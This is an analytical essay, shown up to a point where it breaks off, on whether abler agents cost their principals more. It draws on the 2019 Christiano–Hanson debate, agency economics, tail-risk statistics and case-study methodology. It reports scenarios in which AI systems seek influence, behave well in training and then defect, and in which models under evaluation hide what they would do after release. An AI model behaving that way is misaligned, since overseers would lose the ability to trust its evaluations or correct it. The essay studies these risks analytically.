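# Do abler agents cost their principals more? What anecdotes, counterexamples and statistics can show

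## What is the dispute about?

People often rely on others to act for them. Shareholders hire managers, and voters elect officials. Economists call the person or body that delegates the principal, and the one who acts for them the agent. The two seldom want exactly the same things, and the principal seldom sees everything the agent does, so the principal usually gets less than a perfectly loyal agent would have delivered. This is the principal–agent problem, which has a large literature in economics, with branches in law, sociology and political science.

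Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about a narrower question, whether the principal loses more as the agent becomes more capable. "More capable" here means better at achieving goals across many tasks, whatever those goals are. If the principal does lose more, people who hand work to ever abler AI systems have reason to expect growing trouble, and if not, they can hope for roughly what employers already live with. Both camps appeal to human experience, one citing ministers who overthrew their kings and the other citing ordinary clever people who do their jobs, so the dispute depends largely on what such cases can show.

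### What an agent costs

Suppose a retired baker hires a man to run her shop. He would do the job for £2,000 a month, and she pays him that. A manager of the same ability who cared only about her interests would leave her with £10,000 a month after his pay. The man she hired leaves her with £9,000. He shuts early on slow afternoons, which costs her £700 in profit, and he buys flour from a cousin who charges £300 too much and slips him the difference.

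The £1,000 is her agency loss, which is how much less value a principal gets than an equally able agent would provide by serving the principal perfectly. Agency rent is what the agent gains beyond the payment needed to secure his services. If his free afternoons are worth £200 to him, his rent is £500, including the £300 from the cousin. The other £500 of her loss goes to no one, because the bread was never baked.

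Loss and rent can also be equal. If the baker promised him an extra £600 for every month in which profit reached its full level, he would gain more by working properly than the £500 his old habits bring him. She would then have £9,400 and nothing would be wasted, but he would collect £600 more than it took to hire him.

The classic accounting of these costs, published by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling in 1976, has three parts: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guarantees of good behaviour), and the residual loss that remains after both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this scheme to AI agents. Agency loss in the sense above includes whichever of these costs fall on the principal, since nobody needs to audit a perfectly loyal manager. It also includes losses that involve no conflict of interest. For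 example, an AI agent told to resolve customers' tickets quickly may close them unresolved simply because the instruction left something out.

People use different benchmarks for loss, and the choice can settle the question before anyone looks at evidence. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines agency loss as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system did. By that measure, a loyal but incompetent manager causes a large loss, and abler agents will tend to cause smaller losses simply because they make fewer mistakes. If the benchmark is instead what an equally able, perfectly loyal agent would have done, incompetence alone doesn't count as a loss.

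### The exchange of 2019

The argument began in March 2019 with a blog post by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend). *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described two mechanisms by which people might gradually lose control of their future, without any surprise attack by a malicious machine.

One argument concerns measurement. Machine learning tries enormous numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps people more with goals they can easily measure than with goals they can't. For example, a police force can lower reported crime by preventing crime or by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures, and a stronger search finds more ways to suppress and hide. At first, people notice the problems and fix the measures. Later, the fixes become too complicated for people to reason about, so people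 automate them too, and the automated fixes are again optimized for something easy to measure.

The other mechanism is that training may produce systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano did not know how often this would happen. Performing well in training is a sensible way to gain influence, so such a system would score as well as one that shared its designers' goals. These systems would make themselves useful until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, made human recovery impossible, after which they would have no reason to cooperate. He expected people to grow richer for a time before then. In the short run, he wrote, the forces taking control from humans would not look so different from corporate lobbying or the principal–agent problems of human institutions.

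An economist took up that last comparison. Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read Christiano as predicting that rents and failures would grow so fast with AI capability that people would end up worse off, and catastrophically so. Hanson, of George Mason University, knew of no support for this in the academic work on agency. Researchers there had found plenty of things that make agents harder to manage: hidden information and hidden actions, noisy outcomes, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are unusual or who can easily coordinate with one another. Intelligence was not among them. The literature, in his words, "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents that result are modest. (Whether those models cover a principal far weaker than the agent is a separate matter,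 as is Hanson's view that the burden of proof lies with those who think AI is different.)

Hanson then imagined a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse on average by choosing a smarter agent, or if the pool of candidates became smarter, and he suspected the child would do better.

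Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on AI safety, answered with real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after a reign of 36 days. Armstrong added that advisers have overthrown many adult emperors and tsars too. He argued that economists study settings where institutions punish flagrant betrayal, whereas in politics an agent can sometimes betray a principal completely and get away with it. On this view, Hanson's reassurance holds only if institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, and Armstrong did not think anyone could count on that.

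Hanson replied that scholars of law and politics also use the agency literature. He granted that history contains many agency failures, including some with smart agents, but said that a few such examples hardly show that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter.

This seems right as a point about evidence. A list of betrayed kings doesn't show how many others had able ministers and died peacefully, and finding out would take data on deposed monarchs. But Hanson had relied on similar evidence himself. Arguing with Christiano in the comments under his own post, he wrote that "in human experience" smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents. He named no sample and no measure of smartness, and he counted no losses. That too is an informal generalisation, from cases he didn't name. It may draw on the uneventful cases that Armstrong's list leaves out, but a reader can't check.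 It also differs from the claim that researchers have not found an effect, which is about published work and would be true even if none of them had ever looked.

The two original parties did not agree on what they had been arguing about. In an interview that September, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson recalled denying that the agency problem gets worse when agents are smart. Christiano, he said, replied that he had not been describing an agency problem. Hanson understood the reply to mean that the worry was about the redistribution of wealth, and he was "kind of baffled". Christiano's post partly supports both views. It describes proxies that diverge from what people want and systems that fake good behaviour, which are agency failures by any ordinary definition, but its ending is about who holds power. Christiano commented that this outcome differed little from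 one where AI systems save, accumulate capital and eventually control most of it. Hanson had mentioned that possibility in his own post, as a well-known concern that was not Christiano's.

### What it means for losses to grow

Some of the confusion comes from the word "more", which can mean that a principal loses more in total, loses a larger share of the value created, or has less left at the end. These measures can move in different directions. Suppose an adviser of ordinary ability would bring the young monarch 100 a year if perfectly loyal, but the adviser's idleness and self-dealing cost the monarch 10 of that. The monarch then hires someone twice as able. The figures below are invented and leave out the adviser's normal pay.

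| Adviser | Value if perfectly loyal | Total loss | Share lost | Left for the monarch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| Twice as able, loss in proportion | 200 | 20 | 10% | 180 |
| Twice as able, loss grows faster | 200 | 60 | 30% | 140 |
| Twice as able, loss outruns the gain | 200 | 120 | 60% | 80 |

Hanson guesses that when people do twice as much and get about twice the value, they also lose about twice as much to agency failures, and agents collect about twice the rent. Someone who counts only the total loss will report that it has doubled, even though it is the same share of the value and the monarch is twice as well off. Hanson called this pattern "easy to believe" and gave no data for it.

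The case with a loss of 60 doesn't clearly support either side. Anyone who thinks abler agents are more of a problem can cite it, because both the total loss and the share lost have gone up. But the monarch is better off, with 140 instead of 90. Only the last row matches the prediction that Hanson attributed to Christiano, and it requires a large increase in the share lost. If the abler agent multiplies the potential value by *k*, and the share lost changes from *s* to *s′*, the principal ends up worse off only when *k*(1 − *s′*) is smaller than 1 − *s*. Starting from a 10% loss, an agent twice as able has to waste or take more than 55% before the principal is worse off. For an agent ten times as able, the figure is 91%.

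Economists have also modelled alternatives to proportional growth. In *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*, Biais and Landier (2018) studied investors who hire fund managers for tasks of varying complexity. The investor cannot see whether the manager works. The project returns *R* for certain if the manager works, but fails with probability *p* if the manager shirks. Shirking also gives the manager a private benefit of *b* × *pR*, where *b* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with complexity, because a complicated job has more parts that the manager can skip checking. The manager is paid a wage *w* if the project succeeds, so working earns *w*, while shirking earns (1 − *p*)*w* on average, plus the private benefit. Working is therefore the better choice only if *w* ≥ (1 − *p*)*w* + *bpR*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *bR*.

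So the investor must give the manager a share *b* of the return, even if the manager would have accepted the job for nothing. The whole wage is rent, like the bonus in the bakery. For one period's work the investor keeps *R*(1 − *b*), and both *R* and *b* rise with complexity. For example, if returns of 2, 3 and 3.5 go with shares of 20%, 40% and 60% (made-up numbers), the manager gets 0.4, 1.2 and 2.1, and the investor keeps 1.6, 1.8 and 1.4. The total return rises throughout, but the amount the investor keeps rises and then falls.

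This does not refute Hanson, because the model varies the complexity of the task, not the intelligence of the agent. It would be relevant to abler agents if principals gave them more complex work, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. The model does show that, in ordinary agency theory with fully rational people on both sides, a principal can get poorer while output grows.

A principal deciding whether to delegate at all cares about the amount left, but even that needs careful interpretation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that a more capable AI system also faces different decisions from those its principal would have faced alone. A somewhat misaligned agent can therefore be worth having if it can reach better opportunities than she could. A principal might also sensibly turn down an agent whose judgement she values, if its work would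 lead it into worse situations than she would have faced herself.

In Biais and Landier's model, the last column can fall only so far. Investors can always manage their own money, so complexity stops rising at the point where hiring a manager is no better than doing without one. Armstrong's monarchs had no such limit on their losses. Edward V lost a crown he already held, and probably his life. That is more than any protector could have added to the royal estates, so the share lost in his case would be above 100%.

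### Which agents become abler?

A scaling claim describes how agency loss changes as capability rises, with specified factors held fixed. The 2019 exchange contains at least three such claims, because its participants did not always have the same agents in mind. Hanson made two of them in a single sentence about the twelve-year-old, and Christiano added another in his reply.

In the first comparison, a monarch picks the cleverest candidate from a given pool but could have picked a duller one. Everyone else stays the same, including the courtiers who might watch the new adviser or take over the job. This comparison most resembles ordinary hiring, but it is hard to keep all else equal. An adviser who is far abler than the rest of the court is difficult to replace, and Hanson's list of things that make agency harder includes agents who are more unusual. Armstrong's examples also do not fit this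 comparison very well. Edward V did not choose Richard over a less able protector, and Guangxu did not choose Cixi, who had picked him for the throne.

If the whole pool of advisers becomes abler instead, no adviser gains an edge over the others, and the monarch can use one brilliant minister to check another. But a monarch who dislikes the new terms cannot return to the old pool, because it is gone. Hanson's list also includes the possibility that able agents find it easier to coordinate.

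Biais and Landier's model shows how a change in the pool of managers can hurt principals who choose well every time. Young managers decide how complex a craft to learn before any investor meets them. Even a tiny cost of searching for another manager is enough to stop managers of the same age from undercutting one another. Older managers do compete with the young, but they are close to retirement, so an investor cannot keep them honest cheaply by deferring their pay. Each generation can therefore get away with a little more complexity than the last, so complexity is again what grows. If it starts at the level that is best for investors, managers' rents gradually rise and investors' returns shrink, though no investor has made a mistake. A study of individual hiring decisions could find every one of them sensible and miss the decline.

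Christiano replied to Hanson that the child ruler does worse when the neighbouring king acquires much smarter advisers. Competition between the two kingdoms, and the organisation needed to keep up, become too complex for a child to follow, so the child has to defer more to advisers and give up more influence to them. The harm begins with the neighbour's advisers, even though the child's own advisers might be as loyal as before and take the same share. Hanson was not persuaded that both rivals could end up worse off when abler agents became available to both, and he asked for a concrete model that showed it.

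Christiano's later explanation of his position suggests why the two kept failing to address each other's arguments. He thought AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms, as China's rise makes Americans richer, unless it led to conflict or a race for scarce resources. But he expected people to lose their share of influence over the future, which the table above doesn't measure. For example, a monarch with 180, up from 90, can still lose a border war to a neighbour with 400.

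## Does the claim concern the average, the tail or the worst case?

Hanson argued mainly about averages. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he doubted that the child ruler would be "on average worse off" with a smarter agent, and thought it even less obvious that the child would be "maximally worse off" once agents were as smart as possible. A commenter on Armstrong's post thought this missed Christiano's real worry, which they described as the chance that at least one powerful AI turns dangerous. The commenter suggested considering how real businesses have failed the people they act for, and imagining those businesses staffed by digital copies of human minds. The commenter mostly expected more variance, with greater successes and more damaging failures, which would raise the risk of catastrophe.

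These positions are compatible. Abler agents can cost less on average and still be more likely to ruin someone.

### Three ways to read "more"

Let *L* be the agency loss in a single case and *c* the agent's capability. Agents of equal capability don't all cost the same, so each value of *c* goes with a whole distribution of losses. "Abler agents cost more" can then mean that any of these rises with *c*:

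- the mean, E[*L* | *c*], which is the average loss over all cases at that level of capability
- the tail, which people measure either by the chance of losing more than some ruinous amount *r*, written P(*L* > *r* | *c*), or by a high quantile (losses go above the 99.9% quantile in at most one case out of a thousand)
- the worst case, which is the largest loss that could happen at all, however unlikely

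Hanson guesses that losses grow roughly in proportion to the value at stake. Although he does not draw this conclusion, such growth can raise the chance of a ruinous loss. Suppose a loss of more than 60 would ruin the monarch, and an ordinary adviser has a 1% chance of losing that much and a 5% chance of losing more than 30. If an adviser twice as able doubles every possible loss, and not just the average, the chance of ruin rises from 1% to 5%. In general, if *L* is the ordinary adviser's loss and *r* is the most the monarch can survive losing, P(2*L* > *r*) equals P(*L* > *r*/2), which can't be smaller than P(*L* > *r*). A monarch who has grown richer may be able to survive a bigger loss, and if *r* doubles too, the risk doesn't change. But if the monarch spends the extra income, *r* stays the same and the abler adviser brings the higher risk.

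Which reading matters depends on who bears the loss. A supermarket chain with 2,000 store managers can mostly go by the mean, because no single manager can ruin it and bad luck averages out. Banks budget for expected losses and also hold capital against unexpected ones, up to the 99.9% quantile. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this scheme to AI agents and defines unexpected harm as the distance from the mean to a high quantile. It also notes that the scheme does not work for irreversible harm, which can only be prevented, because money cannot make up for it as it can for a financial loss. An average over many protectors would have been of little use to Edward V, who had only one and could not be compensated for losing his life.

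The worst case is most useful to someone who can cap the possible loss. A parent who gives a teenager a card with a £50 limit knows the most that can go missing without estimating how trustworthy the teenager is.

### Cheaper on average, worse in the tail

In an invented example, two agents do the same job for the same pay. The weak agent loses the principal 5 in one case out of five and nothing in the rest. The strong agent loses 5 in only one case out of twenty, but it also loses 5,000 in one case out of 10,000. The mean loss per case is 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for the weak agent and 0.05 × 5 + 0.0001 × 5,000 = 0.75 for the strong one.

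| Reading | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 90% quantile | 5 | 0 |
| 99.9% quantile | 5 | 5 |
| Mean of the worst 1% of cases | 5 | 55 |
| Chance of losing more than 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Largest possible loss | 5 | 5,000 |

From the weak agent to the strong one, the mean falls by a quarter and the worst case grows a thousandfold. The standard deviation rises from 2 to about 50, so the commenter's guess about variance is also right. The 99.9% quantile, which banks use, doesn't distinguish the two agents, because the disaster is rarer than one in a thousand and a quantile doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. The average of the worst 1% of cases does distinguish them.

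Two-thirds of the strong agent's mean loss comes from a disaster that hardly anyone will see. If the loss from that disaster were 7,500 instead of 5,000, the two agents would have the same mean loss, and at 10,000 the strong agent's would be higher. So even people who care only about the average need to know something about the tail.

If each strong agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, a record of 1,000 strong agents has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1,000) of containing no disasters. At about 6,900 agents, the record becomes more likely than not to contain at least one. Among 100,000 agents, the expected number of disasters is ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000.

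This is the commenter's reading. If each of *n* independent agents has a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a similar formula. Each query to a language model has its own small chance of drawing a harmful answer. If *F* is the fraction of queries for which that chance is no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. The paper tested 309 queries, each in 25 paraphrases, estimated *F* from 30% of them, and used that estimate to forecast the risk over the rest.

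On the "at least one" reading, the risk depends on the number of agents as well as their capability. If firms deploy a hundred times as many agents of the same quality, a disaster somewhere becomes more likely. Anyone claiming that abler agents are more dangerous in this sense should compare equal numbers of abler and less able agents.

It also matters whether the agents fail separately. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to insure AI agents, over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of the underlying models. Suppose the 100,000 strong agents are copies of one model, with a hidden flaw that causes a disaster in all of them or in none. The chance of any disaster drops from near certainty to 1 in 10,000, but the disaster now costs 500 million. The mean loss per agent is still 0.75, but an insurer would much rather cover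 the ten separate disasters.

### What a clean record rules out

If *n* independent cases pass without a disaster, one can be 95% confident that the chance of disaster in each case is no higher than about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true chance is *p*, the probability that all *n* cases pass without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is close to *e*^(−*np*), which equals 5% when *np* is about 3.

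This "rule of three" is well known in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to their fellow surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. For the strong agents, 1,000 cases without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above 3 in 1,000, which is thirty times the true rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such cases.

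Rarer events need far longer records. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a failure to show that they kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, which matches the rule of three. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that the design target for catastrophic failures in commercial aviation is below one per billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophe to show this from flight records alone. Safety engineers therefore also rely on redundancy and on demonstrations that specific kinds of failure are rare enough. Navaie does not propose the aviation figure for AI, because nobody yet has the base rates, or a well-defined list of ways to fail, that would make such a number meaningful.

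How much a clean record shows also depends on how well anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harms, how many patients it covered and for how long. The same questions apply to agents. A steward who has secretly skimmed from an estate for twenty years has a clean record until somebody checks the books. And watching a minister through one quiet year doesn't show how the minister would act in a disputed succession.

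What an agent can carry over from one attempt to the next also makes a large difference. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests in which an AI agent tries each step of a dangerous task separately, starting from a prepared position. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten of its tries at each. If every failure after release sends it back to the beginning, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. A tighter bound, calculated by computer, raises that limit to 185 attempts. The limit is only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has already completed.

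The reason is that an agent that starts over each time needs an unbroken run of successes. With a small chance *p* at each of *k* steps, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is about *Bp^k*. An agent that keeps its progress can collect the successes one at a time, so its chance is about (*Bp*)^*k*/*k*!, which grows much faster as *B* increases. Both results assume that the agent is no better at any step after release than it was in the test, and the test can't confirm that. Navaie mentions the most obvious way this assumption could fail, where an advanced model under evaluation hides what it would do after release.

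To use the rule of three, people must also say beforehand which disaster they are counting. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with failures that nobody has thought of. It bounds the "missing mass", the probability that the next case brings a kind of failure not seen so far. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 1,000 sessions with a coding agent turn up 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%.

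A developer who checks such a figure after every test and stops as soon as it seems low enough will too often stop because of a lucky run of tests. The bound that Li and colleagues construct stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding agents, it was also tighter than the Good–Turing bounds they compared it with. But it limits only how often new kinds of failure occur, not how much loss they cause. In the two-agent example, a missing mass of 1 in 10,000 would account for most of the strong agent's expected loss.

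Using any of these upper limits to compare agents can mislead. Suppose people have 30,000 clean cases with an old type of agent and 300 with a new, abler type. The rule of three gives limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, a hundredfold difference that only reflects how long each type has been around. Abler AI systems are usually newer, so anyone who treats the limit as an estimate will tend to find that danger rises with capability, whether or not it does. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule can be incoherent, and that its pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they have companies use the rule for some side effects that no trial observed. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the resulting frequencies can be higher than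 the real ones.

### When the average misleads

In the example, the disaster always costs 5,000. Real losses vary in size, and in some distributions a few very large losses make up most of the total. Statisticians call these distributions heavy-tailed.

The standard example is a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *x*^(−*a*), for *x* of at least 1. When *a* = 1.16, a fifth of the cases account for four-fifths of the total. Each doubling in size makes a loss about 45% as common but twice as large, so losses between 2 and 4 add about 90% as much to the mean as those between 1 and 2, losses between 4 and 8 add about 90% as much again as those between 2 and 4, and so on. The contributions shrink so slowly that a third of the mean comes from losses above 1,000. These happen about once in 3,000 cases, so a sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of them.

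So the average of a sample is usually too low, but it can be much too high when the sample includes one of the rare losses. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, reports that 92% of single observations from one power law of the 80/20 kind fall below the true mean. In the two-agent example, the average loss in a sample of 1,000 strong agents is almost never close to the true figure of 0.75. Nine times out of ten it is about 0.25, a quarter of the weak agents' average loss. The rest of the time it is 5 or more, at least five times the weak agents' average.

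This limits what Hanson's appeal to "human experience" can establish. If each able agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a person who has dealt with a hundred of them has about a 1% chance of having experienced one. Nearly everyone's experience will therefore be reassuring, whether or not their agents pose such a risk.

Whether agency losses are heavy-tailed is an empirical question, but there is a reason to suspect that they are. Bankers use the term "wrong-way risk" when a borrower tends to owe the most just when it is least able to pay. Multiplying the average debt by the average chance of default then underestimates the expected loss, and underestimates the tail by much more. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives an example for AI agents in which the true expected loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages, and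 the 99.9% quantile is 210 times the expected loss. Adversaries trigger only 3% of all episodes but 98% of the worst hundredth. The example is constructed, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements. The same mechanism applies at a royal court, where a minister is most tempted to seize the throne when the king is weak and has the most to lose.

The evidence on actual AI systems is thin. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author, Trout, works for a company that underwrites AI risks, finds that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the most severe incidents are getting worse. In 2022 the notable case was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths. That looks like the two-agent example, with fewer slips and bigger disasters. But the largest loss on record cannot fall as the record gets longer. AI use has grown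 enormously, so the worst known case would probably have become worse even if the agents had stayed the same. Companies have also put AI to more serious uses, which is a separate explanation.

### How much weight to give a disaster

Anyone who judges agents purely by the worst case will have trouble hiring. The retired baker's manager could burn down her shop, and a cook could poison the whole household. Refusing to delegate doesn't help, because the baker could burn down the shop herself by leaving an oven on. If every option has the same worst outcome, she can't use the worst case to choose between them.

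Comparing worst cases can also hide the effect of capability. A mediocre bodyguard and a brilliant one can both kill a king. The brilliant one may be more likely to get away with it, but the worst case doesn't reflect that difference in probability. The comparison is more informative when the weaker agent couldn't cause the damage at all, as with the loss of 5,000 in the example.

The usual alternative is to weigh each loss by its probability, which avoids treating the disaster as either certain or impossible. A principal who does this can still regard a loss of 5,000 as more than a thousand times as bad as a loss of 5. Suppose two principals have logarithmic utility, meaning that losing a given share of what they own is equally bad whether they are rich or poor. One owns 50,000 and the other 5,100. The strong agent's expected harm is about 22% lower than the weak agent's for the richer principal,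 but more than twice as high for the poorer one, who would lose nearly everything in the disaster. The two principals should therefore hire different agents, even though they have the same attitude to risk and the same information about the agents.

Some people object that such small probabilities shouldn't influence anyone, and call arguments from them "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied in an online comment that people don't normally call it Pascalian to vote, or to enter a lottery with a positive expected return and a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning. If he is right, people ordinarily act on probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000.

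Choosing a probability for a disaster is harder when none has happened yet. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that using the upper limit from the rule of three as a cautious estimate can backfire in a decision, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". After 1,000 disaster-free cases with strong agents, the upper limit of 3 in 1,000 implies an expected loss of 15 from disasters alone, when the true figure is 0.5. A principal who used the limit would reject the strong agent, which is cheaper on average, believing this was the safe choice.

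In their Bayesian alternative, the principal starts with a range of plausible disaster rates, based on what she knows, and updates it on the record. If she considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely at first, she will put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 clean cases. The Jeffreys prior, another supposedly neutral starting point, gives 1 in 2,002. If her earlier knowledge suggested 1 in 10,000, and she held that view about as firmly as if it rested on 10,000 cases, her estimate will move only to 1 in 11,000.

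With ordinary slips included, these three principals expect the strong agent to cost about 5.2, 2.7 and 0.7. The weak agent costs 1.0, so only the third principal would hire the strong agent if they went by the mean. All three have seen the same thousand clean cases, which are too few to outweigh their prior beliefs.

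## What can a single case show?

The three principals each had a thousand cases and still disagreed. People who argue about able agents usually have far fewer, often just one or two that they know well. How much such a case shows depends on the claim it is used to support or refute.

A single case can refute a universal claim. Richard III is enough to refute the claim that able agents never ruin their principals, and İsmet İnönü is enough to refute the claim that they always turn on the rulers they serve. Gehlbach recounts in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* that Kemal Atatürk, for most of his fifteen years in power, relied comfortably on İnönü, a brilliant diplomat and military strategist who later succeeded him as president of Turkey.

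Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, a political scientist's survey of the method, extends this to claims about necessary and sufficient conditions. One case can refute such a claim if the facts are clear enough, and a handful can refute a claim that something "nearly always" happens. The form of the claim also determines where to look. Only a deposition under strong institutions could refute the claim that ministers depose kings only where institutions are weak, so a list of only deposed kings is the right place to search. The same list is useless for refuting the claim that able agents always betray, because a counterexample would have to be an able agent who stayed loyal.

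A single case can also prove that something is possible. Levy compares brief illustrative cases to existence proofs in mathematics, which show that at least one object of some kind exists, but not how many. *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, a conference paper on case-study methods, calls reaching beyond the cases studied in this way "possibilistic generalization."

The same case shows that the worst outcome under an able protector is at least as bad as Edward V's fate. It doesn't show that the worst outcome gets worse as ability increases, because a stupid protector might have been able to do the same.

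None of this touches the claim Hanson made in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, which was about averages.

### One betrayal among ten thousand

A trend can be real and still have exceptions. Suppose able advisers cause their rulers twice the losses that ordinary ones do, 20 against 10 on average, and that losses in each group follow an exponential distribution (many small losses and a few large ones). If we pick one adviser of each kind at random, the abler one will cause the smaller loss a third of the time. Each of those pairs looks like a counterexample, even though we assumed the trend was real. If ability makes no difference, the abler adviser will still cause the larger loss in half of the pairs, and each of those will look like evidence of a trend that doesn't exist.

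The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 means the evidence favours neither.

Suppose ordinary advisers betray their rulers 1% of the time, and we want to know whether able advisers do so at the same rate or at 2%. A historian checks the records of 10,000 able advisers and tells us only that at least one was a traitor. If the cases are independent, the probability of this is 1 − 0.99^10,000 at the lower rate and 1 − 0.98^10,000 at the higher one. The first is about 2 × 10^−44 less than 1, and the second is even closer to 1. Their ratio is practically 1, so we have learned nothing about which rate is correct. Naming three traitors instead of one wouldn't help, since we would expect at least a hundred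 at either rate.

If the historian gives us the count, *k*, the ratio in favour of the higher rate becomes

2^*k* × (0.98/0.99)^(10,000 − *k*)

A count of 100 favours the 1% rate by about 35 trillion to one, and a count of 200 favours the 2% rate by about 10^17 to one. Any count up to 144 favours the 1% rate, and any higher count favours the 2% rate. The true count would favour the wrong rate less than once in 10,000 such searches.

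How much a single reported betrayal is worth depends on how many advisers the historian looked through to find it.

| Advisers searched | Chance of at least one traitor at 1% | Chance at 2% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 2.0 |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 87% | 98% | 1.13 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 99.996% | 1.007 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.000 |

In the top row, the historian picked one adviser blindly, and the adviser turned out to be a traitor. That is weak evidence. If the historian had found the same man by searching 10,000 records for a traitor, the case would not be evidence at all. So anyone who offers an example should also say how they found it.

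A loyal adviser is much weaker evidence than a traitor, even when both are picked blindly, because nearly all advisers are loyal under both hypotheses. Each loyal adviser shifts the ratio by about 1%, so it takes about 68 to cancel one blindly chosen traitor. Someone who has employed thirty clever people without a betrayal has evidence of only about 1.4 to 1 for the lower betrayal rate.

A single case can be strong evidence against a hypothesis that makes it unlikely. If one person thinks able advisers betray once in a million cases and another thinks once in a thousand, finding a traitor anywhere among the 10,000 favours the second person's view by about 100 to 1. Armstrong's kings are therefore good evidence against the view that such betrayals practically never happen, but Hanson never held that view.

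Even the count was evidence about a trend only because the example included the 1% rate for ordinary advisers. In real life, someone has to count those too. One of Armstrong's readers made a similar point about rulers, arguing that if advisers overthrew adult emperors as often as child emperors, that would be some evidence against the idea that a wider gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser makes things worse.

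### The defence of case studies

Many social scientists think single cases can show more than this kind of argument suggests. The best-known defence is Flyvbjerg's *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (2006). Flyvbjerg studied city planning in Denmark, and his teachers and colleagues kept telling him that nobody can generalise from one case. He replies that it depends on the case and how the researcher chose it.

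His best example comes from physics. Aristotle held that heavier things fall faster. After the invention of the air pump, people could drop a feather and a piece of lead in an airless tube and watch them land together. They didn't need a random sample of objects, because the feather and the lead were so different that if they fell at the same speed, practically everything else would too.

The sociologist John Goldthorpe and his colleagues tested the idea that well-paid workers were becoming middle class. They studied Luton, a prosperous English town with high wages and stable employers, where the idea was most likely to hold. They still found an independent working-class culture, which made it hard to believe that the idea held in less favourable places.

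Flyvbjerg also disputes that case studies merely confirm what researchers already think. People who spend years on one case typically report that they had to give up some of their main assumptions. The psychologist Donald Campbell once wrote that single-case studies had "almost no scientific value", but later became one of their strongest defenders. He came to think that a theory about one case also implies dozens of other things about that case, and that a careful researcher keeps the theory only if most of them turn out to be true.

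This is a good defence of case studies, but neither Armstrong nor Hanson had done one. Armstrong wrote about one sentence on each deposed ruler, and Hanson's twelve-year-old was imaginary. An example is unlikely to change the mind of someone who looked it up to make a point.

Flyvbjerg also concedes that large samples are essential for understanding how far something is present in a group and how it varies across cases. Whether losses rise with capability is a question of that kind.

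### When a case should have gone the other way

A single case supports a theory most strongly when the theory succeeds where it was expected to fail. The political scientist Harry Eckstein called cases that can test a theory in this way "crucial". He argued in 1975 that case studies were most valuable for testing theories, although most people thought them least suited to that purpose.

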